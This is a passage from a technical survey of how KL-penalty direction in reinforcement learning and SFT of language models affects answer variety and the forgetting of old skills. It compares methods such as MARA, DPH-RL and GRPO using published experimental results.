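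Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan reach similar conclusions about three recent methods that train on responses from the current model or a recent copy of it:

- SDFT trains a model to match a version of itself that has seen a demonstration. It keeps the old mode if the demonstration's influence is strong enough and the responses it favours still include that mode.
- TTT-Discover trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem, and gives extra weight to high-reward responses. It can lose the old mode if its KL penalty is too weak.
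- OAPL takes its target from a frozen earlier copy of the model. How much of the old mode it keeps depends on how much that copy had.

All three use data close to the model's own output, but each keeps the old mode only to the extent that its target does.

The two-mode model also leaves out prompts. Its old and new modes compete for the same probability, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. This is reasonable for two ways to answer the same question, but a model that learns to prove theorems doesn't have to give up any probability on prompts about database queries. If training includes only theorem prompts, neither the SFT objective nor the reward depends on the answers to database prompts, and any change in those answers comes from parameters that the two tasks share. The theorems don't cover this interference because they give each mode its own position.

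## Language-model experiments on variety of answers

We could write out the target policy in the two-mode examples, but a language model has too many possible responses for that. An experimenter can instead choose a task with only two right answers, count how often the model gives each one, and compare their ratio with the one the theory predicts.

### Choosing between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and give the number in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and everything else earned 0. They trained the model with several random seeds and with β between 0.001 and 0.03. Most runs reached a reward close to 1, but in all except one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. That number was usually 1, which the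 base model already preferred.

Matching the target correctly can't fully explain the collapse here, although GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as its natural result. The numbers 1 and 2 get equal rewards, so the target keeps them in the base model's ratio for any β. That ratio was the same for every run, because all runs started from the same base model with the same prompt. Runs that matched the target would therefore all have ended with the same mix of 1s and 2s, but most ended on 1 and some ended on 2.

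GX-Chen and colleagues don't report the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so we can't tell whether the runs that ended on 1 collapsed much further than the target. If 80% of the base model's valid answers were 1, a policy that matched the target would still answer 2 about 20 times in every 100, and the collapse would go far beyond the target. If 99.9% were 1, the target itself would look collapsed.

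Gradient training can cause this kind of collapse even without sampling error. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each of three outcomes, and starts by giving a valid 1 40% of the time, a valid 2 10% of the time and an invalid answer 50% of the time. With no penalty, the reward raises each valid answer's score at a rate proportional to that answer's current probability, so 1's share of the valid answers keeps growing as long as invalid answers remain. By the time only 1% of answers are invalid, that share has risen from 80% to 97%.

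A KL penalty pulls the ratio back slowly. At β = 0.001, undoing half of the change in log odds would take over a hundred times as long as the change took, and at β = 0.03 about four times as long. In a real model, chance in the early batches could also put 2 ahead, which may be why some runs ended on 2.

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran the task with forward KL and report that an ordinary KL penalty fails in either direction. This fits the theory, because both directions have the same target probability ratio between answers with equal rewards.

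### Correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the target so that all good responses become equally likely. It handles each batch of responses as follows:

1. Choose a threshold and count every response with at least that reward as good.
2. Among the good responses, take the one with the highest probability under the reference policy as the anchor, z.
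3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

The second term in step 3 is a bonus for answers that are rare under the reference policy. In our example, the reference policy gives the algebraic proof 80% probability and the geometric proof 20%, so the geometric proof gets a bonus of β log 4, which is 0.0014 at β = 0.001. This exactly cancels the reference policy's preference for the algebraic proof.

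In many runs of the 1-or-2 task, models trained with MARA learned to give the two numbers almost equally often while still formatting their answers correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues also plotted reward against the entropy of the valid answers for checkpoints from many runs. MARA matched ordinary training on reward and produced more varied answers, with either direction of the KL penalty.

Once every answer in a group is correct, the bonus is the only difference in reward. An algorithm that divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, then scales up that difference, even if the bonus is only 0.0014 beside a reward of 1. An ordinary penalty in the loss isn't scaled up this way. With such an algorithm, part of MARA's advantage at a given β could come from the scaling.

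The bonus is exact only for reverse KL and overcorrects with a forward-KL penalty. In our example with 40% algebraic, 10% geometric and 50% wrong proofs, the forward-KL target produces algebraic proofs 26% of the time and geometric proofs 74% of the time as β approaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a second version that gives every good response the anchor's reward and uses the anchor's reference probability in the penalty. The two versions are equivalent under reverse KL, but only the second makes the two proofs equally likely under forward KL.

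MARA also makes whole responses equally likely, which is different from making answers equally likely. In the 1-or-2 task, a response includes free-form reasoning before the number, and the reward doesn't depend on the content of that reasoning. Far more long, rambling responses than short, sensible ones end in a valid number, so a policy that matched the MARA target exactly would mostly produce rambling responses. A run of 500 steps is unlikely to reach that point.

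### Chat replies and drug molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA with graded rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts from the WildChat collection, using a reward model to score the replies and counting the top-scoring part of each batch as good. For each test prompt, they drew ten replies, scored them with a different reward model and measured their variety in three ways. One baseline was RLOO, a simple algorithm that compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the others.

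| Training | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of reply out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Whether ordinary training reduced variety depends on the measure: wording became more varied, meaning became less varied, and the number of distinct kinds hardly changed. The standard error of the number of distinct kinds is about 0.25, so the gain from MARA with forward KL over RLOO is about twice the uncertainty in the difference, and the gap between the two MARA runs is much smaller than the uncertainty. No run used an ordinary forward-KL penalty, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the penalty.

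A third test used a chemical language model, which writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with ease of synthesis, and each method could evaluate 10,000 molecules. In one of the two tasks, MARA found 6,834 different good molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a standard method. But MARA found fewer molecules that all differed substantially from one another in structure, 59 compared with 67 for REINVENT.

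### Forward KL in SQL training

Li and colleagues use experiments to argue for forward KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. Their main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries. In their method, DPH-RL, the base model first answers each training question eight times. A question counts as mastered if at least six of the answers are right, which gave 2,248 mastered questions and 6,710 others in this experiment. For each mastered question, the method stores a correct answer from the base model and later penalises the policy if that answer becomes unlikely. It trains on the other questions by reinforcement learning without a penalty.

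Li and colleagues tested the penalty on stored answers with forward KL and with Jensen–Shannon divergence. They compared these runs with GRPO and DAPO, both without a KL penalty, and with a run they label reverse KL. All the training questions came from Bird, a SQL benchmark. Spider is a different SQL benchmark, and the mathematics column averages results on six test sets, with 8 to 64 attempts at each problem.

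| Training | Bird, one greedy attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

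On Bird, the reverse-KL and forward-KL runs have almost the same pass@16, and both beat training without a penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reverse KL forces the policy towards a single solution. The forward-KL run leads on the other two measures, by 5.1 points on Spider and 12.5 in mathematics. It is ahead on all six mathematics sets, but about three-fifths of the gap in the average comes from two small ones, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have 70 problems.

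DAPO is the closer comparison for the reverse-KL run because both use the same clipping rule and select samples the same way. The reverse-KL run's pass@16 was 2.8 points higher than DAPO's on Bird and 3.9 higher on Spider, so the penalty helped with SQL. It may have hurt mathematics, where the run's average was 4.2 points lower.

Li and colleagues trained with each method three times and chose the model with the highest pass@16 on Bird, so the Bird scores are somewhat inflated for every method.

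### What differed besides direction

The reverse-KL run applied its penalty to all the questions, using answers from the policy as it trained. The forward-KL run applied its penalty only to mastered questions, using stored correct answers from the base model. The forward-KL penalty raises the probability of those answers, so it is SFT on them, and Li and colleagues compare it to replay. Besides the intended difference in KL direction, the runs differ in which questions the penalty covers, where the answers come from and whether wrong answers count.

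The two runs may not differ in the direction of their KL penalty. Li and colleagues say that their reverse-KL run follows the standard GRPO implementation, whose usual penalty has the gradient of forward KL at each token. If their run uses that penalty, both runs pull the policy towards covering what the base model does, but only one replays the base model's own answers.

The amount of replay had a large effect. Li and colleagues varied how many questions had a Jensen–Shannon penalty:

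| Questions with the penalty | Bird, one greedy attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| All 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

The divergence is the same in every row, yet pass@16 on Bird ranges from 72.4 to 76.6. With the penalty on every question, the model has a higher pass@16 on Bird than the base model, but its greedy accuracy is lower than with plain GRPO. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, describes a similar trade-off in other work, where loosening the reference penalty, including by switching to forward KL, can improve pass@k but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1.

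The strength of the penalty also matters. With Jensen–Shannon, pass@16 on Bird rose from 68.1 at a coefficient of 0.01 to 70.9 at 0.05 and 72.4 at 0.2. The main table compares a Jensen–Shannon run at 0.2 with a forward-KL run at 0.01. For small departures from the reference policy, Jensen–Shannon as Li and colleagues define it is a quarter as large as KL, so 0.2 is equivalent to 0.05 for forward KL, and the Jensen–Shannon run's penalty was about five times as strong in that range.

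A series of runs with α-divergences, which lie between reverse and forward KL, comes closest to testing the effect of KL direction. These runs used the same stored answers and coefficient (0.01) as the forward-KL run. In the notation used for these runs, α = 1 is forward KL.

| Penalty on stored answers | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| α = 0.5 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
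| α = 0.8 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 |

Coverage rises steadily as the loss gets closer to forward KL, which is better evidence that the direction of the KL matters than the comparison with the reverse-KL run. But the forward-KL loss is also the negative log probability of the stored answer, so it raises that answer's probability even if the policy hasn't moved, while the other losses have no effect on it until the probability changes. Over a full sample of the reference policy's answers, this extra push would average to zero at the start of training. Because the store holds only correct answers, it amounts to extra supervised training on them.

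Li and colleagues also built a model that could write SQL solutions in five styles, trained it further and drew 32 answers to each question. Most answers were in a single style after GRPO with the reverse-KL penalty, while training with forward KL preserved much more of the mixture. The replay may explain this too, because the base model uses all five styles and its stored answers would normally include them. If the styles were equally accurate, the target under a reverse-KL penalty would also have kept their proportions, so the collapse must have come from training that didn't reach the target. If one style was slightly more accurate, a weak penalty could have allowed the policy to drop the others.

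### A comparison that favours reverse KL

Yao and colleagues compared the two directions using answers sampled from the policy in both cases. As we saw, their method includes the effect of each token on the divergence of later tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@16 on six test sets. Averaging their figures over the six sets gives:

| Penalty | Average pass@16 |
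|---|---|
| None | 49.5 |
| Reverse KL, k1 | 52.2 |
| Reverse KL, k3 | 52.4 |
| Forward KL, k3 | 47.8 |
| Reverse KL, k3 with baseline | 47.9 |
| Forward KL, k3 with baseline | 46.4 |

Without the baseline, reverse KL with k3 is ahead on five of the six sets. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. If so, the forward-KL run had more variety as measured by entropy, but less as measured by the number of problems it solved in 16 attempts.

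Noise is another possible cause. The k3 formula estimates forward KL from the policy's own samples by averaging u log u − u + 1, where u is π_ref/π. If the reference policy gives an algebraic proof 80% of the time and a geometric one 20% of the time, while the trained policy gives them 99% and 1% of the time, the formula gives 0.02 for each algebraic sample and 40.9 for each geometric one. The estimate is right on average, but nearly all of it comes from the geometric samples, which are one in a hundred. DPH-RL avoids this problem by sampling from the reference policy.

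The baseline rows show how much such details matter. To stop the k3 terms from always pushing in the same direction, Yao and colleagues subtracted a baseline equal to the average penalty per token times the number of tokens left in the response. This also encourages longer responses. For reverse KL, adding the baseline lowered the average by 4.6 points, as much as switching to forward KL without the baseline did. A difference of that size in one small model can't settle which direction is better.

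The larger models give more evidence about reverse KL, though not about forward KL fitted in the same way. Yao and colleagues compared their reverse-KL method with GRPO, with and without the usual k3 penalty in the loss. The averages over the same six sets are:

| Model | Base model | No penalty | k3 in the loss | Reverse KL with later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
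| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

In all three models, pass@16 was 2.7 to 8 points higher with reverse KL than with no penalty. If reverse KL inherently made a policy lose correct solutions, we would expect it to lower pass@16.

### Penalties measured from a moving policy

Some methods measure the penalty from a policy that changes during training, which makes their results harder to compare with the rest. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise divergence from both the starting model π_0 and the current policy π_t. They call both penalties forward KL, but the trained policy comes first, so they are reverse KLs in the terms used here. The target for each round of training is proportional to

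π_0^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β)

where A is the reward minus its average under the current policy, and α sets the weight of the starting model. This α has nothing to do with the α-divergences.

The pull toward the current policy limits each step but has no lasting effect on where training ends. If we repeat the rounds with a fixed reward, the policy approaches π_0 exp(r/(αβ)), suitably normalised, which is the ordinary π* with a penalty strength of αβ. The main experiments used α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, so the final strength would be 0.005, apart from the effect of rescaling the rewards. The final target can therefore be much narrower than π* with a penalty strength of 0.05.

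He et al. fit each round's target by weighted SFT, which minimises a forward KL to the target. On summarisation and dialogue with Qwen2-7B, this method beat the starting model in 92.4% of comparisons on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning on the same dual-KL objective, training was unstable and the reward collapsed. These results support fitting by forward KL for stability and quality, but the comparisons measure reward and win rates, not how varied the answers were.

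In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead use forward KL to protect particular words. They found that GRPO suppresses words such as "wait" and "however" when their probability is low, even though they often begin a new line of reasoning. A general entropy bonus also raised the probability of irrelevant words, and training collapsed even sooner.

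At each token, their method builds a filtered copy of the current policy by removing tokens less than 2% as probable as the most likely one and rescaling the rest. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.012 and 0.008, the threshold is 0.018, so the copy keeps the first three and raises them to about 0.918, 0.051 and 0.031. The method penalises forward KL from this copy to the policy only when the sampled token is unusually improbable, passed the filter and was in an answer that scored below average.

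With Qwen3-14B-Base, this method gave an average accuracy of 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods. Training also stayed stable for about 3,000 steps with Qwen2.5-32B. The penalty makes rare words harder to eliminate, but it doesn't directly preserve the starting model's variety. Once a word falls below the threshold, the copy leaves it out, even if it was common before training.

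The table shows how much these experiments differ.

| Study | Model and task | Penalty measured from | Estimator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, 1 or 2 | Starting model | Not reported | Ordinary penalties fail in both directions |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SQL | Starting model | Reverse: standard GRPO penalty. Forward: log probability of stored answers | Tie on Bird, forward better elsewhere |
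| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Frozen reference policy | k1 or k3, with later tokens | Reverse better on average |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2-7B, summaries and dialogue | Starting model and current policy | Weighted SFT | Higher win rate than GRPO |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, mathematics | Filtered copy of current policy | Forward KL over next tokens, at selected positions | Higher accuracy than earlier methods |

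### Runs with equal reward or equal distance

The same β can restrain a policy more under one KL direction than under the other, so it is fairer to vary β for each direction and compare runs with equal reward or equal distance from the reference policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues plot reward against entropy, which allows this kind of comparison between MARA and ordinary training. The plots cover penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, so MARA's advantage doesn't depend on one choice of strength. But the plots show the two KL directions separately, and were meant to test MARA within each direction.

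To plot reward against KL, He and colleagues varied β, and they found that their method earned more reward at a given KL than the alternatives. But the KL they plot for their method is the weighted sum of the two penalties, with only a tenth of the weight on divergence from the starting model and the rest on divergence from the current policy. A policy 10 nats from the starting model and 0.1 nats from the current policy would be plotted at 1.09 nats. The plot therefore doesn't compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model.

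Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments include runs that happened to reach similar accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and measured both its average accuracy on a single attempt and its pass@k, averaged over seven test sets:

| Training | Single-attempt accuracy | Average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.3 | 65.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 41.7 | 68.0 |
| Reverse KL | 40.6 | 68.0 |
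| DPH-RL, forward KL | 41.4 | 70.4 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 42.3 | 70.7 |

The forward-KL run has nearly the same accuracy as DAPO but scores 2.4 points higher when given several attempts, so its better coverage doesn't come from learning less. Replay could still be the cause. The reverse-KL run has the same coverage as DAPO, and every trained model has better coverage than the base model.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved differently in the same experiment. Its average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 51.8 with GRPO and 49.6 with reverse KL, but only to 54.4 with forward KL. Single-attempt accuracy hardly improved with any of the methods.

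### Training towards a chosen distribution

Some methods choose a varied target and train the policy to match it, rather than changing the penalty. The cleanest test of how KL direction affects this approach is still the theorem-proving experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues. They kept the target fixed and found better coverage but lower single-attempt accuracy near forward KL.

Li and colleagues propose another method of this kind, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization, in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. They argue that GRPO reinforces the first high-reward answer it finds and then stops exploring. This claim is about how training proceeds, and our three-outcome example shows that something similar can happen without a KL penalty.

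*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the practice of maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as a force that merely opposes the collapse. The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability p. The average of r/p under the policy is then Σ r, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the method can have an effect only if training treats the divisor as fixed. The average gradient is then

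Σ r(o) ∇log p(o)

where the sum is over outcomes o. This is the gradient for fitting the policy, by forward KL, to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

On the 1-or-2 task, this target gives each number half the time, regardless of the base model's probabilities. It is also much less sensitive than π* to small differences in reward. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.9, this target gives them in a ratio of 10 to 9, whereas π* at β = 0.001 would in practice never give the second.

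Poor answers can get most of the probability under this target if they far outnumber good ones. With two good answers that earn 1 each and a thousand poor ones that earn 0.1 each, the poor answers get 98% of the probability. The method therefore suits tasks where bad outcomes earn nothing or nearly nothing. Adding a KL penalty moves the target towards the reference policy, which helps if that policy rarely gives the poor answers. Dividing each reward by the outcome's probability also makes training noisy, because a 1% outcome has its reward multiplied by 100 whenever it appears.

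## Language-model experiments on forgotten skills

The experiments on variety measured the number of answers a model gives to the kind of prompt it trained on. Forgetting concerns other prompts, such as requests for code after training on chemistry. In 2025, three groups found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than SFT. If we think of SFT as forward KL and reinforcement learning as reverse KL, this seems to favour reverse KL. But the two methods also differ in their data sources and their targets.

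### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA, to pick up a can. Some runs used SFT on correct answers from other sources, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics. The others used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for common sense and coding, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

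Models trained harder on a new task tend to learn more of it and forget more of their old skills, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task and left old skills almost unchanged, while with SFT old skills declined as accuracy on the new task rose, most sharply in mathematics. SFT showed the same trade-off on chemistry in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

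### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under any training method. This required hundreds of runs, so they used a small network and a task called ParityMNIST. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit with the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on both this task and recognising items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

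SFT needs a specific label for each picture. In one version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. In another, it was randomly either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer.

All the methods fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against the forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digit task. The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains, for several measures of change.

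| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π_0\|\|π) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π\|\|π_0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Size of weight changes | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. It is only a slightly better predictor than reverse KL, and a good predictor of forgetting isn't necessarily a good penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a large change on the new task disrupts old skills.

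### SFT on the nearest correct answers

If distance causes forgetting, SFT should forget little when its labels are close to what the starting network would answer. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. We can calculate how far different sets of correct labels would move it:

| Labels for a picture of a 4 | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|
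| Each even digit 20% of the time | 0.11 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.02 |
| Always 0 | 1.71 |

The top row is the filtered model again. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on labels of this kind, which they call the oracle distribution, and it forgot less than a network trained with reinforcement learning. SFT fits its labels by minimizing forward KL, so the method that caused the least forgetting in this experiment used forward KL.

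They define the oracle as the correct distribution with the smallest forward KL from the starting network. Strictly, this KL is infinite for every distribution that is always correct, because the starting network sometimes gives wrong answers. But if we allow a small probability of error and let it shrink to zero, the best distribution approaches the filtered model, which is also the oracle under reverse KL.

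In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both the new and old tasks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study of a simple classifier, reaches the related conclusion that SFT can forget more even when every demonstration is correct, because it also learns the demonstrations' style. In the digit task, always answering 0 would be such a style.

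### The theorem behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem about why reinforcement learning stays close to the start without a penalty. With right-or-wrong rewards, they describe policy gradient, the standard way to train on rewards, as a repetition of two steps:

1. Sample answers from the current policy and discard the wrong ones. The rest follow the filtered version of the current policy, which is the nearest always-correct distribution to it in reverse KL.
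2. Fit the policy to that filtered distribution by forward KL, as SFT would.

Under certain conditions, this procedure converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. The policies must form an exponential family, in which the log probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, and this family must include an always-correct policy. The conditions also require every policy to give every response some probability, so we have to treat the always-correct policy as a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family.

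Each round of this procedure fits the policy to its own correct answers by forward KL, not to a fixed target by reverse KL, so the mode-seeking account of reinforcement learning doesn't describe these runs.

The theorem also assumes that step 2 fits the filtered policy almost completely, whereas ordinary training takes a small gradient step. In our earlier three-outcome example, gradient training raised the more common right answer's share of correct answers from 80% to 97%. The resulting policy has a reverse KL of 0.77 from the starting policy, compared with 0.64 for an equally accurate policy that kept the 80/20 ratio. SFT on only the rarer right answer would produce a much larger reverse KL of 2.3. Reinforcement learning can therefore keep a policy fairly close to the starting policy even as the policy loses much of its variety.

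### Fresh data

Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions in four ways to find out which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. GRPO and a simpler method used answers from the current model. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, while the simpler method learns only from correct ones. SFT and SimPO, a preference method that also learns from wrong answers, used fixed answers from elsewhere. For the same accuracy, the two methods that used the current model's answers forgot less and moved less from the starting model. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

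Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number puzzle. They measured the average loss of accuracy on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare answers within a group.

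| Model and training task | SFT gain / loss | REINFORCE gain / loss | GRPO gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
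| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A negative loss means that the other skills improved slightly. On MMLU, Llama gained more with GRPO than with SFT and had no measurable loss on other skills. SFT also damaged ordinary chat. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%.

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, using five attempts at each question. The target is the filtered model, as it was for the oracle in the digit task, but this time SFT caused severe forgetting. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks with this form of SFT, compared with 0.3 with GRPO.

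A likely reason is that training missed the target. The forward KL from the starting model was 39.3, apparently summed over each response. A policy that cut its wrong answers from 50% to 1% and kept all other proportions the same would have a forward KL of only 1.6. SFT can also learn accidental details of the stored answers, since it makes two passes through only a few per question.

In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new answers at the start of each pass, and SFT trains on the correct ones. With this method, two Qwen models roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT. Both methods fit their data by minimizing forward KL, so reverse KL isn't necessary for keeping old skills.

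### Does distance always predict forgetting?

Chen and colleagues tested the claim that forward KL from the starting model predicts forgetting. GRPO had both the smallest divergences and the smallest losses, as the claim implies. But the two versions of SFT didn't fit the pattern:

| Training on MMLU | Loss on other tasks | Forward KL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT on its own answers | 34.6 | 39.3 |
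| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT on the larger model's answers | 28.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT on its own answers | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT on the larger model's answers | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For both models, the SFT run that moved further forgot less. Across all of Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and loss was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, which comes from fitting a curve. They also pooled tasks with very different KL values. On Countdown, the smaller Qwen model had a forward KL of 34.9 after GRPO but lost only 0.9 points.

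Work from 2026 is also divided. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with many different settings. As the KL from the starting model grew, safety and helpfulness scores fell, though less in larger models. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared an SFT run with a distillation run on the student model's own outputs. Both drifted almost equally far from the starting model, by a measure other than KL, but the SFT run kept 83% of its earlier performance while the distillation run kept 95%.

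*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old skills than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The paper suggests that this preservation may help explain retention that KL alone doesn't fully predict. KL measured on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but two models with the same KL can forget very different amounts.

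### The dispute over advantages

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven tasks involving images, one after another. By the end, accuracy was an average of 10.4 points below each task's best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On MMMU, a broad test of reasoning about images, the model's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 40.1% with SFT but rose to 54.2% with GRPO.

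Lai and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO updates the model, not to fresh data. They first argued that GRPO makes smaller changes to the parameters that old tasks depend on, by an amount that varies with the spread of the rewards. A later version of their paper emphasises that GRPO updates selectively. An answer's "advantage" is its reward relative to the group's average, so if all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question causes no update. SFT keeps training the model towards the stored answer even when the model already answers correctly. Lai and colleagues say they haven't formally proved this explanation.

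Chen and colleagues object that REINFORCE forgets about as little as GRPO, except for Llama on IFEval, even though it doesn't use GRPO's advantage. This is good evidence that GRPO's particular formula isn't essential, but it doesn't rule out selective updates. If a policy always answers a question correctly, REINFORCE gives every sample a reward of 1, and the expected gradient is the average of ∇log π under π. This average is zero, like GRPO's update, although individual samples still add noise. The same is true of SFT on fresh samples from the current policy. Fresh data therefore produces the selectivity that Lai and colleagues describe, so the two explanations partly overlap.

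In their comparison, SFT also used a learning rate of 10^-5, while reinforcement learning used 10^-6 and a much larger batch. SFT could have forgotten more simply because its updates were larger or more frequent.

### Removing the penalty

The reinforcement learning runs in *RL's Razor* forgot little without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't be necessary for their low forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by running GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The trade-off between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval, where removing the penalty made it worse.

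Lai and colleagues also found little change on their seven tasks, where average accuracy was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it. But training without the penalty became unstable on the later tasks, and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. It also hurt a general skill, which was tested by checking whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. Accuracy on that test with step-by-step reasoning was 88.5% with the penalty and 74.2% without it.

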